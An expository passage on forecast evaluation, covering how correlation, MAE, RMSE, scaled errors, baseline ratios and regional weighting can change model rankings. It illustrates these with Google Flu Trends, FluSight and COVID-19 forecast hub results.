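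Weather forecasters also use the anomaly correlation, which subtracts the long-term average at each place before correlating. Subtracting each state's average in the two-state example would lower the pooled correlation from 0.97 to −1. A constant bias in the forecasts still doesn't affect the anomaly correlation. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, examined its properties by splitting a score based on mean squared error into parts, much as the formulas above do.

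### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate current flu activity from searches, a week or two before CDC could report it. The engineers tested 50 million common search terms, kept the 45 that correlated best with CDC's flu figures, and fitted a line to estimate the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness from the volume of those searches. On 42 weeks of held-out data, the estimates' correlation with CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across nine U.S. regions.

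A new H1N1 flu virus then caused a pandemic in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, compared the original model's estimates with CDC's figures before and during the pandemic. The correlation was 0.906 before the pandemic and 0.912 from March to December 2009. The RMSE tripled, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, because the model's estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 points during the pandemic.

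The correlation also differed greatly between the two waves of the pandemic. It was 0.912 overall, but only 0.290 from late March to the start of August, compared with 0.916 from then until December. Cook and colleagues explain that flu rates ranged more widely in the autumn, so those weeks contributed more to the overall correlation. A large wave can dominate a correlation over time, much as a large state can dominate a correlation across regions.

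Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, checked the system over ten seasons in the whole United States, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. For the spring wave of 2009, their national R² (the square of the correlation) was 0.91, equivalent to a correlation of 0.95. Cook and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.290 for the same model. The periods differ by about a month, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage around the start of May, when reported illness spiked. These differences probably explain most of the gap, since a few weeks can change the correlation a lot in a short record.

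Despite the high correlation, the model missed the spring wave. Olson and colleagues measured the wave's size as excess illness, meaning visits above the level expected without an epidemic. The original model estimated a national excess that was 3% of the excess in CDC's data.

Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one trained on data that included the spring. In the 2012–13 season the new model's estimates were far too high at all three scales.

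| Place | Correlation | Peak, Google Flu Trends | Peak, surveillance | Excess illness, Google as a multiple of surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.95 | 10.6% | 6.1% | 2.68 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.93 | 13.0% | 5.7% | 2.08 |
| New York City | 0.97 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 2.96 |

The system overestimated illness most in New York City, where its correlation was highest, and least in the Mid-Atlantic, where its correlation was lowest. Three places in one season can't establish a general rule, but anyone who used correlation to decide where to trust the system would have chosen the place with the largest overestimate.

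In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, little of this error came from poor correlation. Over the 2012–13 season, Google Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.926 and persistence had 0.924, but the RMSE of Google Flu Trends was 4.45 times as large. By Mayer and Yang's formula, if both forecasts had been given their best possible shift and rescaling, the RMSE of Google Flu Trends would have been about 1% below that of persistence, so nearly all of its disadvantage was in level and scale.

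Olson and colleagues concluded that simple correlation was inadequate for judging such a system, because it often exceeded 0.90 even when the system badly under- or overestimated flu. They recommended also comparing when an epidemic starts and peaks, and its total size. Cook and colleagues had been more favourable, writing that both models "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic, although their table included the tripled RMSE.

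Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues note in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the system had overestimated flu in 2011–12 as well as in 2012–13. Google announced in 2015 that it would discontinue the system.

### Timing, shape and signals that need recalibrating

Correlation can still show whether a forecast runs ahead of events or behind them. An evaluator can shift the forecasts by a week or more in either direction and find the shift that gives the highest correlation. In New York City in the 2009–10 season, Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.51 between Google Flu Trends and emergency department visits. Shifting the estimates by three weeks raised it to 0.89, because they had peaked three weeks too early.

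A single correlation, computed without shifting either series in time, is a much weaker test of timing when waves are slow. In 2012–13 the national estimates put the start of the flu season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late, yet the correlation was 0.95.

Correlation is also useful for judging a signal that someone will rescale before using. Halving the doubled forecast in the first example makes it perfect, while no shift or rescaling can bring the stepped forecast's RMSE below 5. The doubled forecast is therefore better for an analyst who plans to recalibrate, and the stepped one is better for a hospital that plans its beds directly from the forecast. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, for example, fits Google Flu Trends to the scale of each state's CDC data before comparing it with other methods.

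Correlation is unaffected by rescaling, so it also allows a fairer comparison between forecasters who aimed at different error measures. Mayer and Yang compared 32,400 versions of a solar power forecast by their RMSE skill score, the percentage by which a forecast's RMSE is below that of a simple reference forecast. The version with the lowest RMSE scored 36.1% and the version with the lowest MAE scored 33.7%. When computed from correlation instead, the scores were almost equal, at 36.4% and 36.1%. Mayer and Yang call this a potential score, since a heavily biased forecast can also do well on it.

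Recalibration works only if the relationship between signal and outcome stays stable. Google Flu Trends' national estimate of excess illness was 0.74 times the surveillance figure in the autumn of 2009 and 2.68 times in 2012–13. Scaling the estimates up to correct the 2009 error would have made the 2012–13 overestimate worse.

ARGO deals with this by refitting its weights to the most recent two years of data. In 2012–13, its RMSE was 31% below that of persistence.

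Search data have needed more treatment since then. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that forecasts of flu hospitalizations were worse with raw search volumes than with no search data. They grouped related searches, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends before using correlation to choose which searches to keep. The treated data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level, compared with using no search data.

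## How averaging over regions gives the largest ones most of the weight

RMSE and MAE are in deaths or cases. A state with thousands of cases usually has larger errors than a state with dozens, so its errors make up most of the average. A correlation has no units, so an evaluator can average correlations over states without giving any state more weight because of its size.

Suppose one state has 1,000 cases in a week and four others have 20 each. Method A misses by 5% in the large state and by 50% in the small ones. Method B misses by 10% everywhere.

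| | Observed cases | Absolute error, method A | Absolute error, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Each of the four small states | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Mean absolute error | | 18 | 21.6 |
| Mean percentage error | | 41% | 10% |

Method A ranks first on MAE, although method B is five times as accurate in four of the five states. B ranks first if the evaluator converts the errors to percentages before averaging.

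The large state accounts for 56% of A's total absolute error and 93% of B's. Squaring the errors raises its share to 86% for A and 99.8% for B. If B had been exactly right in all four small states, its RMSE over the five states would have fallen only from 44.76 to 44.72.

### Pooled scores and averages of per-region scores

When every state has the same number of forecasts, the pooled MAE equals the mean of the per-state MAEs. With five states and ten weeks, both methods divide the same sum of absolute errors by 50.

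The pooled MAE and the mean of the per-region MAEs differ when some states have more forecasts than others. If a method has an MAE of 50 over ten weeks in a large state and an MAE of 10 over two weeks in a small one, the pooled MAE is 520 / 12 = 43.3, while the mean of the two per-region MAEs is 30. Uneven coverage like this is common because contests often let teams choose which places to forecast. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, did not require a forecast for every location or horizon, according to Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

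For RMSE, the two can disagree even with complete records. When every state has equally many forecasts:

pooled RMSE² = (mean of per-region RMSEs)² + variance of per-region RMSEs

This is the earlier identity for RMSE and MAE, applied to states instead of weeks, so the gap between the two scores widens as the per-region RMSEs become more unequal. This can change the ranking:

| | Method X | Method Y |
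|---|---|---|
| RMSE in a large state | 100 | 90 |
| RMSE in a small state | 10 | 30 |
| Mean of per-region RMSEs | 55 | 60 |
| Pooled RMSE | 71.1 | 67.1 |

Method Y's RMSE is 10 lower than X's in the large state and 20 higher in the small one. Averaging the per-region RMSEs ranks X first, because a difference of 10 counts the same in either state. Pooling the errors ranks Y first, because squaring them before averaging gives more weight to the large state's larger errors. Reporting "RMSE over 51 states" without explaining how the states were combined therefore omits a choice that can change which method ranks first.

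### Medians and wins

The median of the per-region scores is the score of the middle state. In the five-state example, it is 10 for method A and 2 for method B, so B ranks first. The large state has no special influence on the median, and B's would still be 2 if its error there were 100,000. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores forecasting systems on numeric questions in different units, and it reports the median percentage error across questions so that a few very large quantities don't dominate. Gneiting's warning that medians hide catastrophic failures applies here too, since the failure may be in the state with most of the cases.

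Another approach is to count the states in which each method does best. Method B does best in four of the five. Mathis and colleagues similarly report, for real flu forecasts, the share of jurisdictions (the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico) in which each model had a lower WIS than the persistence baseline. They also give each model's overall WIS on raw counts relative to the baseline, where a value below 1 means the model did better.

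| Season | Model | Relative WIS | Jurisdictions where it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 48% |
| 2021–22 | CEID-Walk | 0.93 | 77% |
| 2022–23 | VTSanghani-ExogModel | 0.98 | 35% |
| 2022–23 | UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 1.05 | 80% |

In 2022–23, VTSanghani-ExogModel was slightly better than persistence overall but worse in about two-thirds of jurisdictions. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint was worse overall but better in four-fifths of them. Each model submitted about 80% or fewer of the possible forecasts, which may account for some of the difference.

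One problem with counting wins is that the count depends on which other methods are included. Suppose we add a method C to the five-state comparison, with errors of 9% in the small states and 20% in the large one. C now wins all four small states, A still wins the large one, and B drops from four wins to none. B now has fewer wins than A although neither method's forecasts changed, and C has the highest MAE of the three, at 41.4.

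Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use a steadier version in *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. Their win rate is the probability that a method beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. In the example with three methods, the win rates are 0.8 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for A, so B stays ahead of A. Shchur and colleagues warn that even this rate changes when new models are added, and that it doesn't reflect how large the differences are.

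The second weakness matters most when large errors are rare. In the earlier example of a state that could have 10, 20 or 100 deaths next week, a forecast of 22 had a lower expected squared error than a forecast of 10. But the forecast of 10 is closer whenever the outcome is 10, which has a probability of 0.6. Across many such states in a single week, the forecaster who ignores the chance of an outbreak would have the closer forecast in about 60% of them.

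Corani, Damato and colleagues show the same effect with a simulation in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026). They generated 100,000 short series from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and compared two forecasters, one who knew the true curve and one who believed the standard deviation was 0.85. Both forecast the value that 90% of outcomes should stay below. With four observations per series, the forecaster who knew the true curve had the better mean score, 0.35 against 0.36, but scored worse in 59% of the series. Most of the short series contained no extreme value, so the overconfident forecaster scored slightly better in those and much worse in the rest. With 28 observations per series, the forecaster who knew the true curve scored better in 62% of the series.

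If one of two methods scores better in most regions and there are no ties, the *median* difference between their scores favours it. A comparison of averages uses the *mean* difference instead. When the two conflict, Corani and colleagues recommend trusting the mean, after rescaling the scores so that the series are comparable.

Counting first places can also be misleading when many models are compared. In the Hub's death forecasts, the ensemble was rarely far off and had the lowest MAE relative to persistence of all 28 models, but Cramer and colleagues found that it made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

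### Why errors grow with size

Even a forecaster who knew everything knowable about each state would make larger errors in larger states, by an amount that depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

If deaths happen independently of one another, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A forecast is typically off by about 10 in a state with 100 expected deaths, and by about 100 in a state with 10,000. The expected count is 100 times as large in the second state but the typical error is only 10 times as large, so the larger state is easier to forecast in percentage terms.

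Epidemics add another kind of uncertainty, because infections cause further infections. If a forecaster misjudges growth by 10%, the error is 10 deaths in a state that expects 100 and 1,000 in a state that expects 10,000. The typical error is then proportional to the expected number of deaths, and the variance is proportional to its square.

Real counts usually contain both kinds of variation. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, by Bosse and colleagues, uses a distribution with variance = mean + mean² / 10 as an illustration. At a mean of 10, the two parts are equal and the standard deviation is 4.5. At a mean of 1,000, the second part is 100 times the first and the standard deviation is 318, about a third of the mean.

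Bosse and colleagues also measured the relationship in forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the WIS against the logarithm of the median forecast, which amounts to:

WIS = constant × (median forecast)^β

The exponent β would be 0.5 for Poisson counts and 1 if errors grew in proportion to size. Across four horizons, the estimates were 0.84 to 0.88 for cases and 0.83 to 0.89 for deaths, so when the forecast is ten times as high, the score is about seven or eight times as high. Errors grew nearly in proportion to size, though larger counts were somewhat easier to forecast in relative terms. The regression covers quiet and busy weeks as well as small and large countries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a country's size.

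US states differ enough in population for the exponent to matter. In Census Bureau estimates for July 2025, tabulated by the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training (2026), California has 67 times as many people as Wyoming. For a disease equally common in both states, California's typical error will be 8 times Wyoming's if counts are Poisson, 33 to 42 times with the European exponents, and 67 times if errors are proportional to population.

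If the disease is equally common everywhere and the forecaster equally skilled, we can use the same populations to calculate how much each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. contributes to their total.

| | Equal influence | Absolute error, Poisson counts | Absolute error, proportional to size | Squared error, proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2.0% | 5.4% | 11.5% | 29.8% |
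| Ten largest states | 19.6% | 36% | 54% | 83% |
| Wyoming | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.007% |

In the last column, California and Texas together account for 49% of the squared error, so an RMSE pooled over 51 places mostly reflects the errors in a few states.

Case and death counts are only roughly proportional to population. *Scaling COVID-19 rates with population size in the United States* found that during the first two years of the pandemic, counties with larger populations tended to have more cases per person but fewer deaths per person. If states follow the same pattern, the table understates large states' influence on rankings of case forecasts and overstates their influence on rankings of death forecasts.

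### The national total as one more row

Forecast files usually list the nation alongside the states, and averaging over every row treats the nation as one more region. Suppose 50 states each miss by 10 deaths in the same direction and the national forecast is the sum of the state forecasts. The national error is then 500 deaths, as large as all the state errors combined, so one row out of 51 accounts for half of the total absolute error. It also accounts for 98% of the total squared error, because its squared error is 250,000 and the states' squared errors add up to 5,000. The national row would account for less if some of the state errors cancelled.

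The extra row can change a ranking, as scores from the 2024–25 flu season show. Weekly US admissions passed 50,000 that season. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) reports MAE separately for the nation and for the states. FluSight had 53 regions that season, the nation and 52 others, so the last column below combines the national and state figures with weights of 1 and 52.

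| Method | MAE, nation | MAE, states | MAE, all 53 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7,885 | 154.6 | 300.5 |
| JHUAPL-DMD_mem threshold | 7,031 | 168.7 | 298.2 |

CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model from Carnegie Mellon University, has an 8% lower MAE over the states than a version of Redman and Mullany's model that they built after the season. Adding the national row puts Redman and Mullany's model ahead by less than 1%, because that row accounts for about half of CMU-TimeSeries's total error and 44% of their model's. Their model uses past episodes with similar dynamics to forecast the peak weeks, which they picked with hindsight, and it caps each forecast at the region's highest count in the previous two seasons. So the comparison shows how one row can change the ranking, but it isn't evidence that their model would have beaten CMU-TimeSeries in real time.

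Cramer and colleagues left national forecasts out of their main averages because the large national scores would have strongly influenced the results. Mathis and colleagues also left out the nation, averaging over the states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Both evaluations still averaged scores based on raw counts, so the largest states still had a large influence on the averages.

### Whether large regions should count for more

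Bracher and colleagues defend averaging errors measured in raw counts. They accept that large states and busy weeks dominate an average of absolute errors, but argue that this is meaningful because those are the places and times with the most illness. They compare a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 people die with a forecast of 2 deaths when 4 die. Both forecasts are 50% too low, but Bracher and colleagues think the first deserves a larger penalty because it fails to anticipate 200 deaths, while the second fails to anticipate 2.

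In the five-state example, this argument favours method A, whose errors total 90 cases, compared with 108 for B. If every misplaced dose or bed costs a national agency the same, A's forecasts cause less waste.

Bosse and colleagues point out that if forecasts from every place are equally informative about a forecaster's ability, an average that depends mostly on a few large places measures that ability poorly. Averaging errors in raw counts also gives little weight to the start of a wave. Suppose cases rise from 20 to 40 in one week, and months later fall from 10,000 to 9,000. A persistence forecast misses by 20 and then by 1,000, so the second miss counts 50 times as much in the MAE, although the first was a doubling that a health department would have wanted to know about. Bosse and colleagues saw this pattern in the European Hub ensemble's forecasts for Germany, where overshooting a peak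 added a lot to the score but missing the upswing of July 2021 added little.

A ranking determined by California's errors doesn't help a health official in Wyoming, who should look at Wyoming's own scores. A national planner has good reason to care more about California. But the case for weighting by burden supports MAE better than pooled RMSE. If errors are proportional to population, California, with 11.5% of the population, contributes 11.5% of the absolute error but 30% of the squared error. The number of people affected doesn't justify that 30% share, which would need a separate reason, such as harm that grows faster than the size of the error.

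### Choosing the weights explicitly

An evaluator can also decide how much each region should count and write the weights down. With a score s for each region and weights w that add up to 1:

weighted score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Weights are meaningful only if the regions' scores are comparable. A region's influence is its weight times the size of its errors, so equal weights on raw-count errors still left the large state with 93% of method B's total. Weights work as intended when applied to percentage errors.

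In the five-state example, let w be the weight on the large state, with the small states sharing the rest. Method A's weighted percentage error is 5w + 50(1 − w), and B's is 10 for any w, so A ranks first only if w is above 89%. With equal weights, w is 20%, and A's error is 41% compared with B's 10%. With weights equal to each state's share of the cases, w is 92.6%, and A's error falls to 8.3%, below B's 10%.

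Those last two figures are the total absolute errors, 90 and 108, divided by the 1,080 cases. Weighting percentage errors by counts therefore gives the same ranking as MAE on raw counts. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses this measure, called the weighted mean absolute percentage error, to compare accuracy between individual car models and larger groupings.

Forecasters in other fields choose weights to match what they care about. The M5 competition, a contest to forecast retail sales, weighted products by revenue. *Automobile demand forecasting* averaged errors within each series and then across series, as M5 did, but dropped the revenue weights because a manufacturer planning production needs to know how many cars it will sell, not how much they will earn. Climate researchers often weight errors by area. *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*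 (2026) weights each grid point by the cosine of its latitude, because grid cells shrink as lines of longitude converge towards the poles. A cell at 60 degrees north covers about half the area of one at the equator, so its errors count half as much.

Bosse and colleagues suggest weighting different versions of a score as well as different regions. An evaluator could take a weighted sum of a score on raw counts and a score on their logarithms, with weights that reflect how much users care about large absolute misses and about early warnings.

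An evaluator who picks explicit weights after seeing the results can choose them to favor a preferred method. In the five-state example, method A scores better with a weight above 89% and method B with a weight below it, and an evaluator could defend either choice. Fixing the weights before the forecasts come in, using population or last season's counts, prevents this. Weights based on the outcomes being forecast can also give teams a reason to submit something other than their honest forecast.

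## Dividing by population, past error or a baseline

Before averaging errors over regions, evaluators often divide each region's values by a number such as its population, so that large regions like California don't dominate the average. This doesn't change how the methods rank within a region. Dividing all of Ohio's forecasts and observed deaths by the same positive number divides every method's MAE and RMSE by that number and leaves the correlations unchanged.

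The division matters when the evaluator combines regions. Dividing a region's values by c has the same effect on an average of MAEs as giving that region a weight of 1/c, so anyone who picks the divisors also picks a set of weights. (In a pooled mean squared error, the weight is 1/c².)

All this assumes a single divisor for each region. Percentage errors break the rule, because they divide each week's error by that week's count.

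### Rates per 100,000

Suppose two methods forecast weekly deaths in a state of 10 million people and a state of 500,000.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE in the large state, deaths | 40 | 60 |
| MAE in the small state, deaths | 10 | 4 |
| Mean MAE, deaths | 25 | 32 |
| MAE in the large state, per 100,000 people | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MAE in the small state, per 100,000 people | 2.0 | 0.8 |
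| Mean MAE, per 100,000 people | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Method A is better in the large state and method B in the small one, whether errors are measured in deaths or in rates. A has the lower average error in deaths, but B has the lower average error in rates, because dividing by population makes a miss of one death in the small state count 20 times as much as in the large one. With the 2020 census populations, missing by one death in Wyoming would count as much as missing by 68 in California.

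Dividing errors by population gives states equal influence only if errors grow in proportion to population. If deaths are Poisson counts, Wyoming's typical error per person is about eight times California's, so small states would dominate the ranking, and much of their error would be chance. With the scaling exponents estimated from European COVID-19 forecasts, Wyoming's error per person would be only 1.6 to 2 times California's.

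A team can also train a model on rates but score it on counts. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that came first in CDC's 2023–24 flu forecasting challenge. The team trained it on hospital admissions per 100,000 people, with some further transformations, so that it could learn from states of different sizes together. They converted its forecasts back to admissions before scoring them, so its MAE of 45.6 admissions is an average over raw counts.

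### Scaled errors

Population is a crude guide to how hard a state is to forecast. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by how much the series moved in the past. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is:

MASE = MAE of the forecasts / MAE of one-step persistence forecasts over the training period

The training period is the history that forecasters had before the evaluation began. In the earlier four-week example, the method's MAE was 3. Suppose the state had 0, 4, 2, 6 and 0 deaths in the five weeks before. Persistence forecasts would have been off by 4, 2, 4 and 6 deaths, or 4 on average, so the method's MASE is 3 / 4 = 0.75.

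The squared counterpart is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), a version of which organisers used in the M5 sales competition:

RMSSE = √(mean squared error of the forecasts / mean squared error of one-step persistence forecasts over the training period)

The method's squared errors averaged 10.5. The squared changes in the history average (16 + 4 + 16 + 36) / 4 = 18, so the method's RMSSE is √(10.5 / 18) = 0.76.

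MASE compares a method's forecast error with the error of persistence in the training period, although many people read a value below 1 as "better than persistence" over the forecast period. Over the four forecast weeks, persistence missed by 10 every time, which gives it a MASE of 2.5. Its error was larger than in training because deaths moved faster than they had before, so a method with a MASE of 2 would have beaten persistence over those weeks.

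The horizon also affects MASE, because the divisor comes from forecasts one week ahead, while the forecasts being scored may reach four weeks ahead. If a state's count followed a random walk, in which each week's change is independent of earlier changes, the typical error of persistence forecasts would grow with the square root of the horizon. Their MASE would be about 2 at four weeks and 1.54 averaged over the four horizons.

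Many error measures fail when counts are zero or repeat themselves, but scaled errors usually still work. Hyndman and Koehler compared four simple methods on three real series, including monthly sales of a lubricant and stock returns for Disney. Of the measures they computed, only MASE gave usable values on all three. MASE can therefore be used for a small state with many weeks of zero deaths, as long as the state's count changed at least once in the training period.

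If the count never changed, the divisor is zero and MASE is undefined. A nearly flat history is worse in practice, because it gives an enormous score. Suppose two states have had average weekly changes of 10 deaths and 1 death. Method A has MAEs of 10 and 6, and method B has 18 and 5, so A's error is 8 deaths lower in the first state and 1 death higher in the second. But the MASEs are 1 and 6 for A and 1.8 and 5 for B, so B has the lower average, 3.4 against 3.5. This happens because each death of error in the second state counts ten times as much as one in the first.

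Epidemic data often have such histories. Ray and colleagues note that hospitals began reporting flu admissions to the system behind the challenge in 2020, and that flu activity was very low for the first two years because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Scaling errors by the changes in those two years would mean dividing by unusually small numbers and giving the most weight to the states where flu activity had been lowest. Dividing by a state's average count instead has a similar weakness. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that it doesn't fix the scale of a series with a strong trend.

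The name MASE also refers to different calculations. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) takes the divisor from the context window, the recent values that a model receives as input. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) takes it from the forecast window, the weeks being predicted. In the four-week example, a context window of three weeks (2, 6 and 0 deaths) gives an average change of 5 and a MASE of 0.6. The forecast window gives an average change of 10 and a MASE of 0.3, so the same forecasts can score 0.75, 0.6 or 0.3.

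These two versions can change how methods rank even within one state. Both windows move with the forecasts, so the divisor varies between forecasts, and those made in calm periods get more weight.

### Ratios to a baseline

Another option is to divide a method's error by a baseline's error on the same targets, which adjusts for weeks that were hard for every method to forecast. The baseline can be persistence or another model. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia relative to ARIMA, a standard statistical model fitted to past admissions.

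Ratios are easy to read for one state but can be misleading when averaged across states. Suppose method A has MAEs of 2 and 40 in two states, and method B has MAEs of 4 and 20.

| | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two MAEs | 42 | 24 | B |
| Mean ratio, with A as baseline | 1 | (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 | A |
| Mean ratio, with B as baseline | (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 | 1 | B |
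| Geometric mean ratio, either baseline | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Each method ranks first when it is the baseline. The ranking also depends on the baseline when a third method, such as persistence, is used. If persistence has an MAE of 4 in the first state and 80 in the second, the mean ratios are 0.5 for A and 0.625 for B. If its MAEs are 8 and 40, the mean ratios are 0.625 for A and 0.5 for B. In general, A ranks first whenever persistence's MAE is more than ten times as large in the second state as in the first, although persistence's errors have nothing to do with how good A and B are.

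Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, explain why an ordinary mean of ratios favours the baseline. A method that halves the baseline's error in one region and doubles it in another has ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so it looks worse than the baseline even though the two changes are proportionally equal. They show that MASE has the same bias when each series' errors are divided by the baseline's MAE for that series, because it is then a weighted mean of such ratios.

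The geometric mean multiplies the k ratios and takes the kth root, so that a half and a two cancel. It also makes the choice of baseline irrelevant to the ranking. With b₁ and b₂ for the baseline's errors in the two states, A's geometric mean divided by B's is:

√(2/b₁ × 40/b₂) / √(4/b₁ × 20/b₂) = √(80 / 80) = 1

The baseline's errors cancel when models are compared by the geometric mean of their relative errors. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued for using the geometric mean to summarize computer benchmark results, and forecasters now use it widely. Shchur and colleagues average relative errors this way in fev-bench, but limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task can't decide the result. The ranking is independent of the baseline only while all ratios stay inside those limits.

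Davydenko and Fildes recommend computing each series' MAE first, then taking the geometric mean of the MAE ratios. Taking the geometric mean of individual errors favors methods that are usually very close and occasionally far off. In their simulation, two sets of errors had the same variance, but the set with more extreme values scored 31% better on that measure. When MAE is computed first, this bias shrinks quickly as the number of forecasts per series increases, and they found it negligible above four.

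Different scalings gave conflicting results for monthly sales forecasts from a European maker of household products, where staff had adjusted a computer's forecasts by hand. For the 3,394 upward adjustments, MASE was 0.97 both before and after, so by this measure the adjustments made no difference. The geometric mean of MAE ratios showed a 4% improvement. Errors divided by each product's average sales rose from 0.37 to 0.42, which makes the adjustments look harmful. With the most extreme 5% trimmed, the rise was only from 0.34 to 0.35, so a few products caused most of it.

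The geometric mean has a drawback too, since it treats A and B as equal even though B's errors total 18 fewer deaths. Halving an error of 4 improves it as much as halving an error of 40. That suits an evaluator who wants to know by what factor a method is typically better, but not one who wants the smallest total error.

An evaluator can also average the raw errors first and then divide. With B as the baseline, A's ratio of averages is 42 / 24 = 1.75. This method always gives the same ranking as the averaged raw errors, since it divides every method's total by the same number. The ratio is a weighted mean of the per-state ratios, with the baseline's errors as weights: (4 × 0.5 + 20 × 2) / 24 = 1.75.

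A column headed "relative MAE" could hold a ratio of errors averaged across regions or an average of each region's own ratio. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks, divides each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. Some of its comparisons average the raw errors within each task before dividing, and others average them within each variable. If 51 states formed one task, with each state a variable, the per-task ratio would mostly reflect the largest states, while the per-variable ratios would treat each state separately.

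### Pairwise relative skill when teams skip regions

A ratio of averages also misleads when the two averages cover different forecasts. Suppose a team submits forecasts only for a small state.

| | MAE in the large state | MAE in the small state | Mean of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 54 | 6 | 30 |
| Method A | 27 | 3 | 15 |
| Method C | none | 12 | 12 |

Method C has the lowest mean, although it is the worst of the three in the only state it forecast. The forecast hubs correct for this with a pairwise comparison, which works in three steps:

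1. For each pair of methods, divide one's MAE by the other's, using only the forecasts that both submitted. A's ratio to persistence is 15 / 30 = 0.5, C's ratio to persistence is 12 / 6 = 2, and A's ratio to C is 3 / 12 = 0.25.
2. For each method, take the geometric mean of its ratios, counting its ratio to itself as 1. This gives (1 × 0.5 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.5 for A, (2 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 1 for persistence, and (4 × 2 × 1)^(1/3) = 2 for C.
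3. Divide by the result for persistence, which is already 1 here.

The final scores are 0.5 for A, 1 for persistence and 2 for C. The formula in Ray and colleagues' paper leaves out the ratio of each method to itself, which would change the scores here to 0.35, 1 and 2.83 but makes little difference with 30 methods.

Their results for the 2023–24 flu season include a complete reversal. They compared models that had submitted at least two-thirds of the possible state forecasts and left most of them unnamed.

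| Model | Share submitted | MAE, admissions | Pairwise relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Model #23 | 69.0% | 59.0 | 1.27 |
| Persistence baseline | 100% | 67.9 | 1.00 |
| Other Model #5 | 67.3% | 68.7 | 0.90 |

By raw MAE, model #23 is 13% better than persistence and model #5 is 1% worse. In the pairwise comparison, #23 is 27% worse and #5 is 10% better. Apparently, #23 had submitted mostly easier forecasts and #5 mostly harder ones.

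Pairwise relative skill corrects for missing forecasts but not for size, because each ratio in the first step divides one average of raw errors by another. If method A's MAE in the small state were 12 instead of 3, its ratio to persistence would be 39 / 60 = 0.65, which favors A, even though persistence's MAE there would be half of A's.

The comparison also can't show how a team would have done in places it skipped. In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) evaluated estimates of how common each COVID-19 variant was in each state. Models that covered a single location did better than models that covered every location, possibly because the single-location teams had more local data and got it sooner. The single-location models' scores are not evidence that those models would do well elsewhere.

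### Scores on normalised data

Machine-learning papers often normalise each series before scoring it, usually with the z-score, which subtracts the series' mean and divides by its standard deviation. The mean cancels out of every error, leaving the raw error divided by the standard deviation. An error of one death therefore counts for more in regions where deaths vary less.

*TSFM Meets LLM* reports every MAE on this scale. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another benchmark of forecasting models, computes RMSE from z-scores so that large and small datasets count comparably. This RMSE is in standard deviations, although readers might expect the original units. *LiveHouse-TS* also averages the models' ranks across datasets.

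*Dualformer* (Bai and Kawahara, 2026) is unusual in reporting both scales. It compares the forecasting model of the same name with others on the hourly electricity use of 321 customers, averaging the results over four horizons.

| Method | MSE, normalised | RMSE, original units | MAE, normalised | MAE, original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dualformer | 0.158 | 2,896 | 0.249 | 253.6 |
| PatchTST | 0.161 | 2,884 | 0.255 | 256.6 |
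| iTransformer | 0.161 | 2,762 | 0.257 | 296.0 |
| DLinear | 0.167 | 2,937 | 0.264 | 281.6 |

Dualformer has the lowest normalised MSE, but iTransformer has the lowest RMSE in original units, with Dualformer third. On MAE, Dualformer stays first, while iTransformer falls from third to last. The RMSEs in original units are about ten times the MAEs, so a few very large errors must determine them, probably from the customers who use the most power. Normalising shrinks those errors. Bai and Kawahara warn that normalised scores can look deceptively low, but they don't discuss the changes in ranking.

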